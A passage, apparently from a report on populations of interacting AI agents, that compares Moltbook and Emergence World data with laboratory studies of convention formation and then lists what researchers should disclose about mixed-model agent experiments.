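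The Moltbook results contradict the broad claim that frequent interaction is enough to make agents alike, but not the experiments in which agents quickly agree on a name or give in to a majority. In the naming game that Ashery and colleagues used, agents earned points for matching, while Moltbook's agents had no shared task. The studies also measure different things. An agent may adopt another's answer to a question without writing its next 20 posts on the same topic.

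The laboratory estimates of critical mass can't be tested with data from Emergence World or Moltbook, because nobody planted committed agents in either population and counted how many it took to overturn a convention. The data also can't show whether successful models spread, as the replicator equation predicts, because Emergence World fixed the model of every agent, and Moltbook's public data don't show which models its agents use or what their owners count as success.

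### What to disclose

A report on a mixed population should include:

- the exact version of every model, the dates of the runs, and settings such as temperature, reasoning and memory;
- the full prompts, including goals, personalities and anything agents learn about their partners;
- the number of agents on each model, their roles, and who could interact with whom;
- the payoffs and rules, with any changes made after trial runs;
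- the result of every run, including those that failed or stopped early;
- every wording tried, with its results;
- each model's payoff separately, along with any effect on outsiders;
- what human operators told the agents to do, and when they intervened;
- how the researchers checked the verdicts of any language model used as a judge;
- any stake the researchers have in the outcome.
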